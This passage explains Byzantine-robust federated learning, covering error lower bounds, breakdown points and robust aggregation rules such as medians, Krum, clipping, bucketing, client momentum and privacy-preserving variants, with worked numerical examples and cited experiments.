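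Sampling the noise is gradient ascent with added randomness, so it can find harmful noise in high dimensions. If the penalised loss is strongly concave, the samples reach the maximum quickly, but plain ascent does too. If the loss has several peaks, the randomness lets a sample escape a poor one, though the time to cross a dip of depth $b$ at temperature $\tau$ grows like $e^{b/\tau}$. With $b=0.5$ and $\tau=0.05$, that factor is about 22,000, and halving the temperature squares it.

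## What can be guaranteed when some clients send arbitrary updates?

A Byzantine client can choose the message that most harms the method in use, whereas random noise would do as much harm only by chance. As before, at most $f$ of the $n$ clients are Byzantine, and the goal is a low $F_H$, the average loss of the honest clients. The server knows $f$ but not which clients are Byzantine. The Byzantine clients may see everything the other clients send.

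### An error that no method can avoid

Suppose three clients report losses of $w^2/2$, $w^2/2$ and $(w-1)^2/2$, which are minimized at 0, 0 and 1, and one client may be Byzantine, so its report may be false. If client 3 is Byzantine, the best model for the honest clients, 1 and 2, is $w=0$, but if client 1 is Byzantine, the best model for clients 2 and 3 is $w=0.5$.

The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it produces the same model. The distances from that model to 0 and to 0.5 add up to at least 0.5, so one of them is at least 0.25. The safest choice is $w=0.25$, which leaves an excess loss of $0.25^2/2=1/32$ in both cases. More rounds or faster computers would not help, because the messages would still be identical. Choosing the model at random doesn't help either, since the expected distances also add up to at least 0.5.

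If client 3's optimum were at $D$ instead of 1, the unavoidable error would be $D/4$. A guarantee therefore needs a limit on how much honest clients can differ. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, use the condition

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in H}\|\nabla F_i(w)-\nabla F_H(w)\|^2\le G^2+B^2\|\nabla F_H(w)\|^2\quad\text{for all }w,$$

where $H$ is the set of honest clients. $G$ limits the disagreement that remains at the optimum, and $B$ lets disagreement grow as the model moves away from it. They prove that for strongly convex losses with curvature of at least $\mu$, no method can guarantee an excess loss below

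$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2.$$

In the example, clients 2 and 3 have gradients $w$ and $w-1$, each 0.5 away from their mean, so $G^2=0.25$ and $B=0$. With $\mu=1$, the formula gives the 1/32 found above. When $B=0$ and a small share of clients are Byzantine, the bound is of order $\frac fn G^2/\mu$, as Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) also show in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*.

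The ambiguity disappears if the server holds the training data, as it may when training runs on rented or borrowed machines. The server can then give the same batch to $2f+1$ machines and accept the answer that at least $f+1$ of them return. It can't do this in federated learning, because the clients keep their data.

### How many Byzantine clients are too many?

If half the clients are Byzantine, they can send the same updates that honest clients with a different optimum would send, and no method can determine which half is honest. Allouah and colleagues prove that differences between honest clients can lower this limit on the Byzantine fraction, called the breakdown point, to below one half.

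To see why, let client 1 have the loss $(w-z)^2/2$, client 2 a constant loss, and client 3 the loss $w^2/2$. The honest optimum is $z$ if client 3 is Byzantine and 0 if client 1 is. Client 2 is honest in both cases, but its loss doesn't favor either model, so the server can't tell whether client 1 or client 3 is honest. Since $z$ can be any number, the error has no limit, even though only a third of the clients are Byzantine.

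The same construction gives the general formula. Let $f$ honest clients have the same quadratic loss and the other $n-2f$ honest clients have constant losses. The heterogeneity condition then holds with $G=0$ and $B^2=(n-2f)/f$, which rearranges to

$$\frac fn=\frac1{2+B^2}.$$

Any guarantee requires $f/n$ to be below this value. Setting $B=0$ would restore the limit of one half, but that assumption fails even for simple least-squares regression. For example, if one client's loss is $w^2/2$ and another's is constant, their gradients are $w$ and 0, and the difference grows without bound as $|w|$ increases.

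For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show that the condition always holds with $B^2=2L_{\max}/\mu-1$, where $L_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of any client's loss and $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of the average loss. If $L_{\max}/\mu$ is 10, then $B^2$ is 19 and the limit is one Byzantine client in 21. Some datasets may satisfy the condition with a smaller $B$.

They also looked for the breakdown point experimentally by training logistic regression on MNIST. Ten honest clients each held digits of a single class, and one to nine Byzantine clients reversed the sign of their gradients. All four robust aggregators they tried failed once more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine, which matches the theorem's limit if $B^2$ is about 2. The experiment is consistent with the theorem but doesn't confirm it, because four rules failing under one attack doesn't prove that every method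 would fail.

### What a robust aggregator promises

For a robust aggregator $R$ applied to the updates $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the standard definition requires

$$\|R(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\|^2\le\kappa\cdot\frac1{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2$$

for every set $S$ of $n-f$ clients, where $\bar x_S$ is the average update in $S$ and $\kappa$ is now the robustness coefficient. The condition has to hold for every $S$ because any of these sets could be the honest one.

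The earlier updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 100 have a median of 1.05, and $f=1$. If 100 is forged, the honest mean is 1.0 and the honest variance is 0.0067. The median's squared error is 0.0025, or 0.375 times that variance. If 0.9 is forged and 100 is genuine, the honest mean is 34.03 and the median is off by 33. The definition allows this error because its square, 1,088, is only half the honest variance of 2,176. No aggregator can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$, which is 1/2 here.

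Four rules are common:

- The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the clients' values separately for each model weight.
- The trimmed mean drops the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values for each weight and averages the rest.
- Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, and returns the update with the smallest sum.
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of distances to all the updates. Because the distances aren't squared, a far-away update pulls no harder than a nearby one.

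The table shows each rule's output for the four numbers and the value of $\kappa$ it guarantees, where $r=f/(n-2f)$. The $\kappa$ values come from *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026).

| Rule | Result for 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 100 | Guaranteed $\kappa$ | Value for $n=20$, $f=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 25.75 | none | none |
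| Coordinate-wise median | 1.05 | $4(1+r)^2$ | 5.06 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.05 | $6r(1+r)$ | 0.84 |
| Krum | 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 (tied) | $6(1+r)$ | 6.75 |
| Geometric median | anything from 1.0 to 1.1 | $4(1+r)^2$ | 5.06 |
| Best possible | – | $r$ | 0.125 |

As $f$ goes to zero, so does the trimmed mean's coefficient, but the other three rules' coefficients stay at 4 or above. Those three rules can fail even without an attacker. In an example from Karimireddy and colleagues, an odd number of honest clients each send $+1$ or $-1$, in nearly equal numbers. The true mean is about 0, but Krum and both medians return $+1$ or $-1$.

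The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median agree in one dimension but can differ a lot in higher dimensions. If three clients send $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, the coordinate-wise median is $(0,0,0)$, so the model does not move even though every client sent a nonzero update. The geometric median is $(1/3,1/3,1/3)$, which is also the mean. The coordinate-wise median can fail in a similar way when each client holds examples of a different class.

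### Exact search or a convex problem

One way to use the limit on $f$ is to find the $n-f$ updates that lie closest together and average them. For the four numbers, this gives 1.0. But trying every subset becomes impractical as the number of clients grows. There are 4,845 subsets with 20 clients, 4 of them Byzantine, but about $5\times10^{20}$ with 100 clients, 20 of them Byzantine. Checking them at a billion per second would take about 17,000 years.

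Even a completed search finds only the tightest group, which may not be the honest one. For the clients with optima 0, 0 and 1, it picks 0. If the client at 1 is honest, the error is 0.5, twice the unavoidable error.

The geometric median takes far less computation because the sum of distances it minimizes is convex. The Weiszfeld algorithm starts from a guess, averages the updates with weights inversely proportional to their distance from that guess, and repeats from the new average. Starting from the plain average of the four numbers, 25.75, the estimate moves to 10.9, 4.5, 2.2 and then 1.4. But the geometric median does not recover the exact mean of the honest updates, because the distant update still pulls the result a little to one side.

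*Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning With Adaptivity to Data Heterogeneity* (Zuo, Yan and colleagues, 2024) combines this rule with several local steps per round. Each client sends the average of the gradients from its local steps, and the server weights clients by their numbers of examples. If gradients are bounded and Byzantine clients hold less than half the data, the method converges to a neighbourhood of a stationary point, and this neighbourhood shrinks as data heterogeneity decreases. However, the server needs reliable example counts, because a client that inflated its count could claim a majority of the data by itself.

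Wang and colleagues compare convex and non-convex rules. The Huber loss, which is convex, is quadratic up to a distance $\tau$ and linear beyond it, so a distant update always pulls on the estimate with force $\tau$. With $\tau=1$, minimising the total Huber loss for the four numbers gives 1.33. Centred clipping, a popular rule that caps the length of every difference from the current guess at $\tau$, amounts to gradient descent on this loss and has the same bias. Wang and colleagues propose a truncated quadratic loss, which is non-convex and flat beyond $\tau$, so distant updates have no pull. Minimising it for the four numbers gives exactly 1.0.

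But the truncated loss is not convex. With $\tau=1$, a search that starts at 100 stays there, and one that starts at 25.75 also stays put because no update is within the radius. The method therefore depends on a good radius, but the radius in the theorem depends on the distance from the current guess to the true honest mean, which the server has to estimate. In a demonstration with 19 two-dimensional updates, including 9 forged updates clustered around $(10,10)$, the truncated rule found the honest mean near the origin even when it started from the average of all 19. The Huber rule moved away from the honest mean even when it started there.

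Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) make the choice of clients part of training in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*. They minimise $\sum_i\lambda_iF_i(w)$ over both the model and the weights $\lambda_i$, with at most $s$ non-zero weights and a cap on each. If $s=n-f$ and the cap is $1/(n-f)$, the only permitted weightings drop $f$ clients and weight the rest equally, so the problem is the same as the subset search. A higher cap lets the server give unequal weights to the clients it keeps, for example to compensate when dropping the others has left one class of data underrepresented.

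Their algorithm, FedLAW, avoids the search by changing the weights gradually:

1. Clients send their gradients, and the server takes a trial step with the current weights.
2. Clients send their losses and gradients at the trial model.
3. The server raises the weights of clients whose gradients agree with the weighted average and whose losses are low.
4. It keeps the $s$ largest weights, adjusts them to meet the cap and sum to 1, and takes the real step.

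This method requires two exchanges per round and may not find the best subset, because the joint problem is non-convex. In a run on MNIST with skewed data and 40% malicious clients, it kept the malicious clients' weights low, while the honest clients' weights stabilized.

The worst-client objective can give a forger influence if it reports a large loss. Minimising over the weights does the reverse and favours clients that report small losses. A forger can also report a small loss, so the server would need some check on those reports. An honest client may also be dropped if its data are hard to predict. If the clients have optima 0, 0 and 1 and $s=2$, dropping the client at 1 gives the lowest weighted loss, whether or not that client is honest.

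### From one aggregation to a whole training run

Robust gradient descent is ordinary gradient descent with $R$ in place of the average. Combining the definition of $R$ with the heterogeneity condition shows that the squared error of the aggregated gradient is at most

$$\kappa G^2+\kappa B^2\|\nabla F_H(w)\|^2.$$

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, point out that the attack affects this analysis only through the absolute and relative errors in the server's gradient, so existing theory on optimisation with inexact gradients applies.

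A step still points downhill as long as the error is shorter than the true gradient, which is certain when

$$\|\nabla F_H(w)\|^2>\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}.$$

Allouah and colleagues prove that training reaches this level on average over the rounds, even for non-convex losses, provided that $\kappa B^2<1$. With the best possible $\kappa$, the condition is $f/n<1/(2+B^2)$, and the remaining squared gradient is $fG^2/(n-(2+B^2)f)$, four times their lower bound. Robust gradient descent would therefore be close to the best possible method if an aggregator with the best $\kappa$ were available. Gaucher and colleagues come fairly close with a Huber-type rule whose coefficient is $2f/(n-3f)$. With 2 Byzantine clients out of 20, this coefficient is 0.29, compared with the best possible value of 0.125.

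The remaining error disappears if $G=0$, meaning that one model is optimal for every honest client. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that large neural networks often come close to this because they can fit all the training data. Honest gradients then shrink towards zero during training, which makes forged ones easier to detect. The theorem requires $B^2$ to be less than a constant divided by the share of Byzantine clients. It also covers only the average loss of the honest clients, and Karimireddy and colleagues leave aside attacks that change the model's behaviour on a few chosen inputs.

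The inexact-gradient view also shows that accelerated methods, which use information from earlier steps, need fewer rounds than gradient descent but are more sensitive to relative errors. The number of rounds grows with the condition number $L/\mu$, the ratio of greatest to least curvature, for gradient descent, but only with its square root for accelerated methods. For a condition number of 100, acceleration therefore needs about a tenth as many rounds. Ignoring constants, gradient descent tolerates $\kappa B^2$ up to 1, while earlier analyses of acceleration required it to be below $\mu/L$, or 0.01 in this case. Gaucher and colleagues raise the limit for acceleration to $\sqrt{\mu/L}$, or 0.1.

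If $B$ is as large as the condition number permits, the tolerable share of Byzantine clients is about 1% for gradient descent and 0.1% for the accelerated method, compared with 0.01% in most earlier analyses. With $B=0$ there is no relative error, and acceleration does not reduce robustness. Gaucher and colleagues also consider a server that has its own approximation of the honest loss. The number of rounds then depends on the difference between the second derivatives of the two losses, which can be much smaller than $L$, but each round requires more computation on the server.

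### Small biases that add up

All of this assumes exact gradients. In practice, clients compute gradients on small random batches, so honest updates vary widely, and a forged update within that range looks normal. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026) stress in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* that a robust aggregator alone can't stop an attacker who adds a small bias in the same direction every round.

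Suppose each of 25 clients' gradients has a random error with standard deviation 1, so their average has a typical error of 0.2. A bias of 0.1 in that average is too small to notice in any single round. But over 10,000 rounds, the random errors mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 20, while the biases add up to 1,000.

The remedy is to reduce the scatter before aggregation. With client momentum, each client sends a running average of its gradients,

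$$m_i\leftarrow\beta m_i+(1-\beta)g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the newest gradient. This is the same average as in stochastic SCA, with $1-\beta$ in place of $\rho$. For $\beta=0.9$ and a slowly changing model, it cuts the variance of the random error to about 5%, so the standard deviation, and with it the room to hide a bias, shrinks by a factor of 4.4. The averaging has to happen on the clients, because averaging the server's results over time would remove the random error and keep the bias.

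Karimireddy and colleagues prove that with client momentum and a suitable aggregator, the error due to random batches goes to zero as training continues. The error due to heterogeneity remains, because momentum makes each client's updates more consistent over time without making them more similar to other clients' updates.

### Mixing updates before aggregation

Bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues propose for heterogeneous data, makes the aggregator's inputs more alike. Each round, the server shuffles the updates, averages them in groups of $s$, and passes the group averages to an ordinary robust aggregator. In the example with equal numbers of $+1$ and $-1$, a random pair averages 0 half the time and $+1$ or $-1$ a quarter of the time each. The median over many pairs is therefore nearly always 0, the true mean.

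Bucketing in groups of $s$ reduces the variance between honest inputs by a factor of $s$, but one Byzantine client can contaminate its whole group's average. With 25 clients, 5 of them Byzantine, groups of two give 13 averages, of which at most 5 are contaminated. Groups of three give 9 averages, of which 5 could be contaminated, a majority. Wang and colleagues note that groups of two can lower an aggregator's breakdown point from 1/2 to 1/4.

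Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on MNIST with the digits divided among clients by class. In one test, all 20 clients were honest, but some digits were much rarer than others. In the other, 5 of the 25 clients were attackers that copied one honest client's updates, so no filter could identify them by their content. The table gives test accuracy without bucketing and with groups of two.

| Aggregator | No attackers | With bucketing | Copying attack | With bucketing |
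|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Accuracy below 90% in the test without attackers meant the model had learned only the two or three most common digits. Bucketing recovered most of the lost accuracy for the two medians, but Krum was still far less accurate under the copying attack. The plain average was the most accurate under that attack, but only because copied updates are never extreme.

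In a wider test with five kinds of attack, bucketing helped almost every aggregator. With 53 clients and centred clipping, buckets of two still worked when nearly a quarter of the clients were Byzantine. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend centred clipping in practice, but the right clipping radius depends on the spread of the honest updates. They set it with a simple rule that worked in their experiments.

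*A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) points out that bucketing may fail to make the honest inputs more alike in some rounds, because the groups are random. Nearest-neighbour mixing avoids this by replacing each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest updates, itself included. For updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 100 with $f=1$, the first three become 1.0 and the last becomes 34.03, so the median of the mixed updates is 1.0. But comparing all pairs of clients takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues cite a result that mixing improves an aggregator's guarantee when the share of Byzantine clients is below $\kappa/(8+9\kappa)$, which is less than 1/9 for any value of $\kappa$.

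Erbani and colleagues try to remove the disagreement between clients that differ mainly in how often each class occurs. A client's gradient is roughly an average of one gradient per class, weighted by the classes' shares of its data, so they have each client reweight its examples to match class proportions announced by the server. If a phone holds 90 photos of cats and 10 of dogs and the announced proportions are equal, each cat photo counts 0.56 times and each dog photo 5 times.

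This requires no extra computation and works with any aggregator. But the ten dogs now determine half the gradient, which makes it noisier, and weighting can't supply a gradient for a class the client lacks. If the server estimates the proportions from what clients report, Byzantine clients can lie about their data, though Erbani and colleagues argue that this has a limited effect.

### Rounds with a Byzantine majority

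A server that contacts only a few clients per round can select a Byzantine majority by chance. If 20 of 100 clients are Byzantine, a random group of ten has a Byzantine majority with probability 0.4%. Over 1,000 rounds, the chance of this happening at least once is 98%. When it does, no aggregator that sees only the ten updates can protect the model.

Otsuka and colleagues solve this with a cache. Their method, DeMoA, keeps the latest momentum of every client on the server and aggregates all $n$ vectors each round, fresh or old. Byzantine clients then never exceed their share of the whole population. If the server contacts each client with probability $p$, the update is

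$$m_i\leftarrow(1-\alpha p)\,m_i+\alpha\nabla F_i(w)\ \text{ if contacted},\qquad m_i\leftarrow(1-\alpha p)\,m_i\ \text{ otherwise},$$

where clients use random batches to estimate the gradient. Averaged over the random choice of clients, this is ordinary momentum with weight $\alpha p$ on the new gradient. Shrinking every vector by the same factor also produces less variance than leaving the vectors of absent clients unchanged.

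In tests that trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20% Byzantine clients and contacted 10% of all clients per round, DeMoA was the most accurate method, even in cases where existing methods failed. It adds no communication, but the server has to store a vector the size of the model for each client. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so this takes about 4 gigabytes for 100 clients and 44 terabytes for a million. Old momentum is also unreliable if the model has changed a lot since the client last participated.

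In *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, Malinovskii (2026) clips gradient differences. If an honest gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, its change between two models is at most $L$ times the distance between them. A server that clips reported changes to this length leaves honest ones intact and limits the harm a Byzantine majority can do. Otsuka and colleagues object that an earlier method of this type needs large batches or full gradients, which require a lot of computation in deep learning.

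### Adding privacy

Privacy makes robustness harder because it hides the individual contributions that a robust aggregator compares. User-level differential privacy requires that replacing one client's entire data set changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^\epsilon$, plus a small $\delta$. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, prove that for a model with $d$ weights, the expected squared gradient of $F_H$ can't in general be smaller than a constant times

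$$\frac fn\,G^2+\left(1+\frac fn\right)\frac{d\,G^2\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2(n-f)^2}.$$

The first term is the error due to Byzantine clients, and the second is mostly the error due to privacy. They interact only through the factor $1+f/n$, which is below 1.5, so requiring both robustness and privacy adds little more error than the sum of what each adds separately.

The Byzantine and privacy terms differ greatly in size, though. With 1,000 clients, 100 of them Byzantine, and with $\epsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the Byzantine term is $0.1\,G^2$, ignoring the constant, and the privacy term is $0.05\,G^2$ for a model with 784 weights and about $60\,G^2$ for one with a million. Having ten times as many clients with the same Byzantine share reduces the privacy term by a factor of 100 but leaves the Byzantine term unchanged.

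Adding noise to a robust aggregate is not enough to reach this bound, because the noise must be large enough to hide the largest change that one client can cause. If 51 clients send $+1$ and 50 send $-1$, a single client switching from $+1$ to $-1$ moves the median from $+1$ to $-1$ but moves the average by about 0.02. Hiding one client's influence therefore takes about 100 times as much noise for the median as for the average.

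Xiang and colleagues' algorithm, ByzULDP, reduces this sensitivity on the server. After clients clip their gradients and apply momentum, the server replaces each message $m_i$ with

$$\beta\tilde R+(1-\beta)m_i,$$

where $\tilde R$ is the noisy aggregate from the previous round. It then aggregates these mixtures and adds new noise. With $\beta=0.9$, all differences between clients shrink tenfold, and so does the median's largest possible jump, from 2 to 0.2. The server can add correspondingly less noise in each round, although successive steps then share much of it.

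For strongly convex losses, the error that remains after long training matches the lower bound up to constants. For non-convex losses, the part of the error that training can remove falls like $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds. The algorithm assumes that clients trust the server, which sees every message before adding the noise.
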